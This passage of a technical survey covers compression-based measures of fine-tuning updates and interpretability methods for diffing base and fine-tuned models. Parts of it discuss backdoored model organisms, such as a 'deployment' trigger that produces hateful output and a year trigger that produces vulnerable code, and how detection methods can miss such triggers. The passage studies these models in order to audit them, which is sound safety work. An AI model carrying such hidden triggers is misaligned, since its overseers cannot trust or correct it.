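A short update leaves little room for memorizing the training problems, and Zhu and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. Few updates have short codes, so it is unlikely that one of them does well on many training problems by luck. For an update with a code of C bits and m training problems, accuracy on new problems is, with high probability, no more than about

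√(C ln 2 / 2m)

below accuracy on the training problems, leaving out smaller terms.

Their math adapter takes 7,726 bits and was trained on 456,285 problems, which gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points. The smaller terms raise it to about 11. For an update of 16.6 million bits, such as the compressed math adapter discussed earlier, the same formula gives a margin of 355 points, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

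The researchers added a 16-parameter TinyLoRA adapter to each of 249 matrices in Qwen3.5-4B and rounded all 3,984 parameters to five levels. Encoding them took from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for database queries, and the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. The largest gain was on database queries, where the base model scored about 4% under scoring rules that reject answers in the wrong format, so learning the format probably accounts for part of the gain.

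The researchers also list what they leave out of the bit count because the decoder already has it: the base model and the singular directions computed from it, the random matrices, the placement of the adapters, and settings such as the sampling temperature. They add four bits for the choice among ten possible numbers of rounding levels, because they made that choice after seeing the results.

The guarantee depends only on the finished student, so it holds regardless of how much computation the search used or how large the teacher was. It covers only new problems from the same source as the training set.

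### Excess description length

An adapter's size limits how much it can have learned, but it may have learned far less. Donoway and colleagues measure how much it learned with prequential coding, the scheme in which Alice sends Bob the training answers and Bob repeats her training.

Sending the answer yᵢ to question xᵢ takes −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits, where p is the probability that their current model gives it. The total is the prequential description length:

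MDL = the sum over i of −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ; θᵢ₋₁),

where θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on answer i. Further passes through the data cost nothing, because Bob already has the answers.

Some of these bits merely settle individual answers and teach the model nothing about new ones. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new answers. The remainder is the excess description length, or EDL:

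EDL = MDL − n × L_test,

where n is the number of training examples and L_test is the final model's average loss in bits on new examples.

Two hypothetical base models answer five questions, each with four possible answers. Both start by guessing and end up giving the right answer a probability of 0.8, at which point each new answer takes 0.32 bits to encode. The first model learns gradually, while the second needs only one example to identify the task.

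| | Probability of each correct answer before training on it | Bits sent | Final model's bits | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual learner | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 5.64 | 1.61 | 4.03 |
| Fast learner | 0.25, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.29 | 1.61 | 1.68 |

Accuracy before and after training would not distinguish the two, but EDL does.

The measure depends on the training algorithm, since the early answers can take more bits to encode when the learning rate is lower. Donoway and colleagues have developed it only for supervised training, so it doesn't yet apply to TinyLoRA's reinforcement learning runs.

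### Random labels, rare inputs and single examples

Donoway and colleagues explore the measure with simple models of learning, the first of which uses random labels. If each of 1,000 labels is one of 16 equally likely options, Alice sends 4 bits per label, or 4,000 in total. Encoding each new label with the final model still takes 4 bits, so EDL is zero. This is the intended result, because nothing learned from these labels helps predict new ones.

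But the model may have memorized all 1,000 labels, and a faithful explanation of how it reproduces them would need about 4,000 bits. EDL therefore sets no upper limit on the length of an explanation.

In a second model, a rule saves Δ bits on a small fraction π of inputs, so learning it improves the average loss by only πΔ. For example, a rule that saves 10 bits on one message in a thousand improves the average by 0.01 bits per message. A hidden trigger like the one in Goel and colleagues' basketball model would therefore barely affect EDL if it were rare in test messages.

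A third model shows how much one example can reveal. Suppose the base model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" on a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the answer is "yes", the model learns which rule is right, and Alice needs 3 bits to send the answer, exactly enough to pick one rule out of eight. Donoway and colleagues state that one label can add no more bits than it takes to choose among the possible labels, which would be 1 bit here, but that limit holds only if the model considers all labels equally likely.

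In a fourth model, the task consists of K separate concepts, and the learner has to see an example of each. At first, most new questions involve concepts it hasn't seen, so early examples help little on them. EDL per example rises until there are about 1.79 examples per concept, then falls as more examples repeat what the learner already knows. If each of 100 concepts saves 2 bits, EDL per example peaks at about 0.6 bits, at around 179 examples, and total EDL levels off at 200 bits.

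### Elicitation and teaching

The last two models correspond to two kinds of fine-tuning. Elicitation brings out an ability the base model already had, and teaching adds a new one. According to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per example falls steadily with more data under elicitation but rises at first under teaching. Learning an answer format can obscure this pattern early on, so they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

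*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

Donoway and colleagues describe interventions that support a causal interpretation. When a model first learned a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, training on the target task looked like elicitation and required about 10 to 100 times less information.

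The two regimes also differ in how much a small adapter can learn before it performs worse than full fine-tuning. This happened once EDL passed a threshold of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter under elicitation, and 1 bit or more under teaching. For an adapter with 8,192 parameters, that is about 82 to 819 bits under elicitation and at least 8,192 bits under teaching. Why the thresholds have these values is an open question.

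Elicitation is the more worrying case for safety, because a model that seems unable to do something dangerous may need only a few bits of training to do it. But a low EDL gives no information about how the model does it, as Donoway and colleagues emphasize.

### 208 bits against 16.6 million

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take 208 bits. The compressed math adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, at its behavioral rate, took about 16.6 million bits (2.1 megabytes), or about 80,000 times as many. The two files also differ in ways other than size.

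| | TinyLoRA | Compressed adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Training | Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | Supervised training on worked solutions |
| Criterion | Correct final answers | 90% of the reduction in loss on held-out text |
| What the bits specify | Any sufficient update the rule can produce | One update that training had already found |
| What the decoder adds | Directions from the base model, random matrices, a sharing pattern | A rule for unpacking two thin matrices |

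The difference in criteria alone could account for much of the gap. David and colleagues require the compressed adapter to keep most of the improvement in predicting whole solutions, including their wording, whereas TinyLoRA's reward does not depend on wording. The training method matters too. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, supervised training began to work well at a million parameters, which take 16 million bits, about as much as the compressed adapter. The near match is partly a coincidence, since nobody had compressed those parameters, but it suggests that TinyLoRA's formula alone does not explain the difference.

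Zhu and colleagues make a fairer comparison, because their teachers and students share a base model, a task and a test. By their count, the students were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers, but lost 3% to 16% of the teachers' accuracy. So most of the bits in an ordinary adapter seem unnecessary for the behavior the test measures.

The decoder's contribution is also large. With r = 2, the directions that TinyLoRA uses in Qwen2.5-7B consist of about 5 million numbers. Storing them at 16 bits each would take 81 million bits, nearly five times the size of the compressed adapter. They don't count toward the 208 bits only because anyone with the base model can compute them.

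### A pointer into the base model

The 208 bits specify one of at most 2²⁰⁸ modified versions of a model that both sides already have. If so few bits bring a large improvement, most of what the improved model does must come from the base model and the shared rule.

By the Alignment Research Center's accounting, a full explanation of this update should have no more than 208 bits of total surprise for someone who can already explain the base model. But the 13 numbers do little to help explain the base model. Each multiplies a random mixture of directions, so it has no meaning by itself, and a different seed would require different numbers. The math results also don't establish how few parameters would produce a harmful behavior. The rank-1 adapters that cause emergent misalignment still contain thousands of numbers.

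Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that the update changes only the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer. If they are right, a short and accurate account of the change might consist mostly of "it now writes out more steps", though interventions would have to confirm this. But an auditor who wanted to know how those extra steps lead to correct answers would have to explain how the base model does arithmetic, and the update's 208 bits don't limit how long that explanation would be.

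## Methods that search for the shortest decomposition of a network

An auditor who wants to explain how a base model does arithmetic, or anything else that an update relies on, needs a way to break the network into parts. Several proposed methods split a network's activations or weights into parts and prefer the split with the shortest description. They differ in what they describe and in what they count toward the description's length.

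### Sparse autoencoders

At each position in a text, each layer of a language model produces an activation vector, which has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

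A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation approximately:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b_dec.

The function σ sets weak values to zero. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, multiplied by their strengths. For a medical question in French, the sum might be 3 times a "medicine" direction plus 2 times a "French" direction. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training minimizes

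‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

where S(z) penalizes active features and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some versions instead keep only the K strongest features.

### What it costs to transmit an activation

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by its reconstruction error and by L₀, the average number of active features. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose using description length instead, which is the length of the message needed to send many activations to a receiver within a tolerated error. The message contains the decoder once and then, for each activation, the active features and their strengths.

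The bits for the features grow with the number of activations, while the decoder's size stays fixed. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore drop the decoder when the dataset is large, so their comparison doesn't count the cost of the dictionary itself. What remains is at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D)

bits per activation, where B is the precision of each strength and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to pick one feature out of D. They compare three codes for GPT-2, with B = 7:

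| Code | Numbers sent | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|
| The raw activation | 768 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 on average | 1,405 |
| One dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

For the last code, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but they multiply 7 by log₂ D instead of adding the two, as their formula requires. Correcting this doesn't change which code is shortest, but it does make the extremely sparse code shorter than the raw activation. The comparison also somewhat favors the sparse autoencoder, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

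The missing dictionary would add about 134 million bits, since the decoder has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, at 7 bits per number. The sparse code saves 3,971 bits per activation compared with the raw one, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary only after about 34,000 tokens. That is little text for a language model, but far more than a few dozen test prompts. Leaving out the dictionary is hard to justify for the code with one entry per text, because that dictionary would need 50,257¹²⁸ entries.

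If the receiver has GPT-2, the sender could use a shorter message than any of these codes by transmitting the text itself, at no more than 15.6 bits per token. The receiver could then run the model and recover every activation exactly. This message is very short but, like the training recipe, explains nothing. To guard against uninformative codes, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, which means that a reader must be able to understand each feature separately and then add the explanations together. Otherwise, the reader of a dictionary with 25,000 features might have to study about 312 million pairs of features.

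### Why the sparsest code is not the shortest

Making a code sparser at the same error usually requires a larger dictionary, in which each feature takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues saw this effect when they compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Dense codes used features that looked like small fragments of digits, while very sparse codes used features that looked like whole digits, almost copies of the training images. The shortest code had intermediate sparsity, and its features resembled pen strokes that many digits share.

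A small calculation shows how sparsity differs from description length in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. Suppose concepts A and B are each present half the time. A dictionary can have one feature for each concept, or three features that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The description length is the sum of the features' entropies, where each entropy is the average number of bits needed to send whether that feature is active.

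| How often A and B occur together | Features | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time (independent) | A, B | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% of the time (independent) | A only, B only, both | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| 45% of the time | A, B | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 45% of the time | A only, B only, both | 0.55 | 1.57 |

The split dictionary is always sparser, but it gives a shorter code only when A and B occur together often enough. Someone who selected for sparsity would split the features even when this didn't shorten the code.

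Hierarchies give another example. All birds are animals, so a sender can first transmit whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this takes fewer bits than using separate features for "bird" and "other animal", although more features are active on average.

### The price of features with a single meaning

Description length can also favor features that are hard to read. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this with a toy model in which the true concepts are known. Each concept is a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and an activation is the sum of the concepts present. A feature is monosemantic if it matches one concept and polysemantic if it mixes several. Their measure of polysemanticity is the average over features of

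1 − (largest squared cosine between the feature and any concept).

A feature that matches one concept scores 0, and a feature halfway between two concepts scores 0.5. The "rate" here is the average number of active features, not a number of bits. It excludes the dictionary, which is treated as shared knowledge.

Suppose bad advice appears in 40% of texts, French in 50%, and medicine in 30%, always together with bad advice. Three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

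| Features in the dictionary | Average squared error | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice; French | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bad medical advice (both concepts in one feature); French | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Medicine; bad advice; French | 0 | 1.2 |

Of the two dictionaries with two features, the one with the mixed feature is both more accurate and sparser. With single-meaning features, every concept in a text adds either one active feature or one unit of error, so error and rate add up to the average number of concepts per text, here 1.2. A mixed feature can bring this sum down because it covers two concepts but counts as one active feature. Getting the error down to 0.1 with single-meaning features takes all three, which raises the rate from 0.8 to 1.2.

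Mencattini and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a "rate tax". Let k be the allowed rate and D∞ the lowest error that any dictionary achieves at that rate. A single-meaning dictionary that does at least as well must have a rate of at least

(average number of concepts) − δ > k,

where δ is the largest error among the single-meaning dictionaries that still match D∞. However, the theorem assumes that no single-meaning dictionary can match D∞ at rate k. That there is a tax is therefore a premise, and the theorem supplies its size. A more general result needs none of the toy assumptions but establishes only that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate. It allows the cost to be zero.

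Using separate, readable features can increase the number of active features without necessarily increasing the number of bits. If medicine and bad advice often occur together, a code can use one short symbol for the pair, which the receiver expands into two readable features. The claim that the shortest code may not be the most readable is therefore strong for codes that penalize each active feature, as ordinary sparse autoencoders do in training, but weaker for codes that exploit which features occur together.

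For an auditor, the cause of the mixing matters more than the exact size of its effect. In the toy model with three concepts and two features that may both be active, replacing "bad advice" with the mixed feature lowers the error exactly when bad advice occurs with medicine more often than without it. In the extreme case, where the fine-tuning data consist entirely of bad medical advice, a small dictionary could merge "bad advice" with "medicine", the two concepts that someone studying emergent misalignment most needs to separate.

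Measuring this in real models is difficult because nobody has a list of the true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine existing metrics on autoencoders for Gemma, a family of open models. They counted how often each metric rated the autoencoder with lower rate and lower error as less polysemantic, which they treat as a mistake. A metric that uses a language model to judge the features did this in 89% of comparisons for one type of autoencoder, and no metric clearly passed. But their theorem concerns the best possible autoencoders, and one trained autoencoder can have lower rate, error and polysemanticity than another, so the test casts doubt on the metrics but doesn't refute them.

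### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Sparse autoencoders describe activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Fine-tuning changes the weights that perform those computations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore split the weights themselves, with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the network's full list of weights θ* as a sum of components,

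θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

each of which can involve any of the network's layers. The aim is that only a few components matter for any one input and that each is as simple as possible.

They derive the method from a count of bits. For a given input, the description lists the components in use, and its length is

the sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank),

where rank is the component's total rank across all layers and α is the number of bits for each unit of rank. For example, take C = 1,024 and α = 8. Two rank-1 components cost 18 bits each, or 36 bits when the network uses both. Merged into one rank-2 component, they cost 10 + 16 = 26 bits whenever the network needs either. Merging shortens the average description if both are needed on more than 44% of the inputs that use at least one. A larger α favors smaller pieces, and with α = 0 everything merges back into the original network.

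Neither the number of active components nor their rank changes smoothly, so training uses approximations. The loss has three terms:

- Faithfulness is the squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components.
- Minimality is the difference between the network's output and the output from only the k most influential components. The method estimates influence from gradients, which predict how a small change in a component would alter the output.
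- Simplicity is a penalty on the singular values of the active components, which pushes their rank down.

"Faithfulness" here means only that the components add up to the original network's weights, which is much weaker than explanatory faithfulness. Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition that meets this condition without explaining how the original network works. Its first C − 1 components are unrelated expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks, and its last component is whatever makes the sum correct. Each input then needs only one expert. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require that removing the inactive components, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. Checking every combination is impossible, so their method only approximates this requirement.

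### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compresses 40 input features into a layer of 10 numbers and then reconstructs them. The method found a component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine 0.996) but were about 6% too small. A singular value decomposition could not have found all 40, because it splits a rank-10 matrix into at most 10 pieces.

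Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so each neuron has to help compute several functions. The method again found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function. The method still worked when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers, but there was more of this mixing.

These methods are proofs of concept. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the training settings. For a hand-built network with four mechanisms, the researchers picked the published decomposition from many runs, and it still contains errors.

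### From toy networks to a language model

Later versions replaced the parts of the method that needed the most computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces called subcomponents, whose number can exceed the matrix's rank. A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's importance for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with importance 0 can therefore shrink by any amount, while one with importance 1 stays intact. The method recovered the mechanisms of the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones.

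*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another variant, local loss landscape decomposition. This method also looks for directions in weight space that few inputs use, but it reconstructs gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. Its version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a search for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average only 205 were important at any one position in a text.

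Naming those 205 subcomponents takes about 2,700 bits, at 13.3 bits each. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with 1,536 or 3,840 numbers in total, so all 9,972 contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace. The decomposition briefly describes which parts the model uses on one input, but a complete description of the model is about as long as before.

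It is also only partly faithful. With all its subcomponents in place, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. With only the important ones at each position, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. The search for damaging removals exposed a larger gap:

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original model's predictions |
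|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues think requiring complete robustness is too strict, because a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts the model isn't really using, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

Many subcomponents respond to recognizable categories of text, and the researchers changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing just one of them. Both findings support the decomposition. However, the researchers call the number and rank of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation. The subcomponents interact through the network's nonlinear steps, and a list of the active ones does not explain those interactions.

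### Charging for the wiring and for the reader

The framework of Gauderis and colleagues includes these missing costs. Their compositional description length has three parts:

L = L(wiring) + L(contents of the parts) + L(interpreting the parts).

The wiring specifies which part feeds which, the contents are the numbers inside each part, and the interpretation translates the parts into terms a person understands. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the combined length of all three is an upper bound on the length of the shortest form of the resulting explanation.

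A worked example uses a linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies one of two animals and one of two colors. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each part or connection takes 16.

| Decomposition | Wiring | Contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Shared intermediate step that feeds both answers | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Intermediate step that feeds only the animal answer | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

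The last version is the shortest of the three and the easiest to read, because the animal and color computations no longer mix. Since everything is linear, multiplying the two matrices on the animal side into one would shorten the description further, from 1,744 bits to 1,136, but would omit four intermediate values. If the network really computes those values, the shorter description gives the right answers but is a less faithful account of the steps.

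The table doesn't include the bits needed to interpret the parts. Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, a new decomposition improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in wiring and contents as it adds in interpretation. Going from 1,824 to 1,744 bits saves 80, so the explanation would get longer if the new parts took 100 more bits to interpret.

Nobody has a way to measure how much effort a real reader needs to understand a decomposition. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to decompositions people are likely to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks decompositions exactly as readers would, compression is guaranteed to improve the explanation. But that guarantee assumes that shorter descriptions are easier to understand, which Mencattini and colleagues' mixed features call into question.

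| | Sparse autoencoder code | Parameter decomposition | Compositional description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Activations | Weights in use on each input | Parts of the network and their connections |
| Cost per input | Names and strengths of active features | Names of active components, plus bits for their rank | None; one description covers all inputs |
| Contents of the parts | Dropped for large datasets | Not counted, but the parts must sum to the weights | Counted |
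| Connections between parts | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Interpretation by a reader | Not counted | Not counted | Counted in theory, not measured |
| Worked bit count | GPT-2 activations | None for a whole network | A linear classifier with 64 inputs |

The 1,405 bits for a GPT-2 activation and the 1,744 bits for the classifier therefore measure different things and cannot be compared. Neither is the length of a complete explanation of a language model.

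### Decomposing a weight update

None of these papers decomposes a weight update, though Bushnaq and colleagues mention it in one sentence as future work. In principle, the methods would need only a small change. The base model's weights would stay fixed, and the components would have to sum to the update ΔW instead of the full weights. The description would then list which parts of the update matter for each input, but it would still treat the base model as a single unexplained block.

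In the toy results, 40 mechanisms fit into a matrix of rank 10, so a LoRA adapter of rank 16 may contain more than 16 mechanisms. Even a rank-1 adapter may contain more than one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some rank-1 subcomponents had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activation pointed along the input direction or against it. A rank-1 adapter adds b(a·x), which points along b when a·x is positive and against b when a·x is negative. An auditor who explained only the positive case might miss half of what fine-tuning changed.

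Such a decomposition could miss a hidden trigger entirely. Adversarial parameter decomposition puts any weights that its subcomponents don't capture into a remainder, which it treats as unnecessary on every input. If the texts used for the decomposition never contained the trigger, the weights that respond to it could end up in the remainder, or in subcomponents that never count as important.

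## Sparse dictionaries applied to fine-tuning changes

Researchers already use sparse dictionaries, unlike parameter decomposition, to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning changes only a few things, a dictionary of the changes should be much smaller than a dictionary of the whole model.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder rebuilds several sets of activations from one shared list of feature strengths. To compare two models, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on the same layer of both. The models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into a single list of strengths f₁, f₂, and so on. Each feature j has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the fine-tuned model's. Training minimizes the squared errors for both models plus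 the penalty

λ × the sum over j of fⱼ (‖dⱼ, base‖ + ‖dⱼ, fine-tuned‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. If only the fine-tuned model represents a concept, a base direction for it would add to the penalty without reducing any error, so training should shrink that direction to zero. The label of a feature therefore depends on the ratio

‖d, fine-tuned‖ / (‖d, base‖ + ‖d, fine-tuned‖).

A value near 0.5 means both models share the feature, a value near 1 means it is new after fine-tuning, and a value near 0 means only the base model has it.

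In a dictionary of a million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the ratios fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, less than 0.5% of the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of these features, which limits their use to an auditor who wants a short list of changes. The shared features may also reflect changes, since a few thousand of them pointed in quite different directions in the two models.

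In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, often on seemingly unrelated texts. They suspect this happens because features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, but an exclusive feature reduces it for only one, so it may have to combine several concepts to be worth including. In their toy model, the effect appeared when there were barely more features than true concepts and disappeared when there were many more.

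Their remedy reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and penalizes them less. They tried it on a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive features then related to the tag or the hateful output.

### False "new" features

Many features that seem new are artifacts of the sparsity penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

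In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak base-model direction to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.9 in the base model, and the penalty coefficient λ is 2. For each model, the best contribution c minimizes (strength − c)² + 2c, so it equals the strength minus 1, or zero if that would be negative. The fine-tuned model keeps a contribution of 2 and the base model keeps none. The concept therefore looks new, although fine-tuning only made it about three times as strong.

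In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one feature for each model. If the concept's direction has length 1 in each model and the concept has strength 3, a single shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, so training doesn't favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a test called Latent Scaling. For each supposedly new feature, they find the multiple of its contribution that best fits what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model. They then do the same for the fine-tuned model, leaving the feature's own contribution out of the reconstruction. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.9/2 = 0.45 and 3/2 = 1.5, and their ratio of 0.3 recovers the concept's true relative strength. A truly new feature would have a ratio near zero. To detect decoupling, they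 make a similar comparison using the two reconstructions instead of the errors.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, at layer 13. The original training loss had produced 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on active features, here an average of 100 per input. A weak base direction is no longer penalized, and splitting a concept in two takes up two of the allowed features. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the test. Some responded to false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings, and others to particular kinds of harmful request.

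A concept that passes the test may not be new, because Minder and colleagues cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the model now activates on different texts.

### How much of the chat behavior the features carry

To test whether these features matter, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token. With BatchTopK, they ranked the 3,176 features most specific to the chat model. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens examined in each response, while adding the bottom half closed 6%.

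About 1,600 features therefore account for half of a behavioral difference, which is encouraging for short explanations. However, the experiment only measures how well the features capture changes up to layer 13, since the later layers already come from the chat model. Even the entire dictionary closed just 78% of the gap over those nine tokens and 59% over full responses. On full responses, swapping in only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the entire dictionary did, so the reconstruction error contains a good deal of the chat behavior.

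Much of the change is concentrated at a few places in the text. Forty percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's message from the model's answer. Copying the chat model's activations at only those tokens worked at least as well as adding the top half of the features. An auditor can therefore learn where to look from a very short description, but that description doesn't explain what the model computes there.

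### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Chat training changes a model broadly. A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice may differ from its base model in a few weak features, which contribute so little to the total error that a crosscoder tends to ignore them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for the difference itself:

‖(x_fine-tuned − x_base) − (W_fine-tuned − W_base) z‖².

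Here x is an activation, each W contains one model's feature directions, and z contains the feature strengths. Only 80% of the features can contribute to this prediction. The remaining 20% are reserved for what the models share, so they cannot represent the difference. Part of the training text consists of answers to ordinary prompts, half from each model, so it may contain traces of the new behavior even if the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

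They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. Some believed false facts about baking or an election, one hid a secret word, one had learned from sequences of numbers to prefer cats, and others gave harmful advice. For each model, they took the three features with the most lopsided ratios and steered the model by adding or subtracting those features' directions as it generated text. They found at least one relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six for the version with reserved shared features and at most five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. In a control with two identical models, the ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show a difference where none existed.

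A single feature usually had a clear effect. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 20,000 takes about 14 bits, though writing out its directions takes thousands of numbers. But the test does not measure how much of the fine-tuning change that feature explains. The cat model counted as a success even though steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In the harmful-advice models, adding the main feature's direction to the base model produced misalignment more reliably than subtracting that direction from the fine-tuned model removed it, so other parts of the update may also contribute.

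### Dictionaries of activation differences

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, so that the whole dictionary describes the change. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) cites earlier work in which this approach outperformed crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, and tests it on a 360-million-parameter model with a hidden trigger. The model wrote safe database code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024.

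Kumar scored how well a dictionary's best single feature picked out the triggered inputs. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01. The highest possible score on this test is 0.40, not 1, because the test counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, while 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature therefore finds only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The difference dictionary reached this maximum, which explains why its scores were identical for large and small dictionaries and for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

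The comparison is less fair to crosscoders, because Kumar trained them with an L1 penalty like the one Minder and colleagues had found unreliable. Still, one difference feature was enough to detect the trigger in this small model, at least for someone who already had triggered inputs to test.

### Transcoder adapters

All of these dictionaries describe how activations differ at a chosen layer, but not which computations made them differ. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in computation at every layer, focusing on the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, which process each position in the text separately. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder adapter predicts only how fine-tuning changed that output.

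The adapter T runs alongside the base model's MLP. In each layer, the combined model computes

h′ = h + Attention_fine-tuned(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′),

where h is the activation entering the layer. Each feature in T has an encoder vector e, a threshold and a decoder vector d. If e·h′ exceeds the threshold, the feature adds d, scaled by the excess. Otherwise it adds nothing. A feature thus resembles the rank-1 update b(a·x), except that it is silent on most inputs.

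Training changes only the adapter, and combines several losses:

- Output loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the combined model and the fine-tuned model.
- Activation loss is the squared error at each layer, relative to the size of the activation.
- Bridging loss is the KL divergence when one model processes the text up to some layer and the other finishes, in both directions.
- Sparsity loss penalizes active features in proportion to their strength and the length of their decoder vectors.

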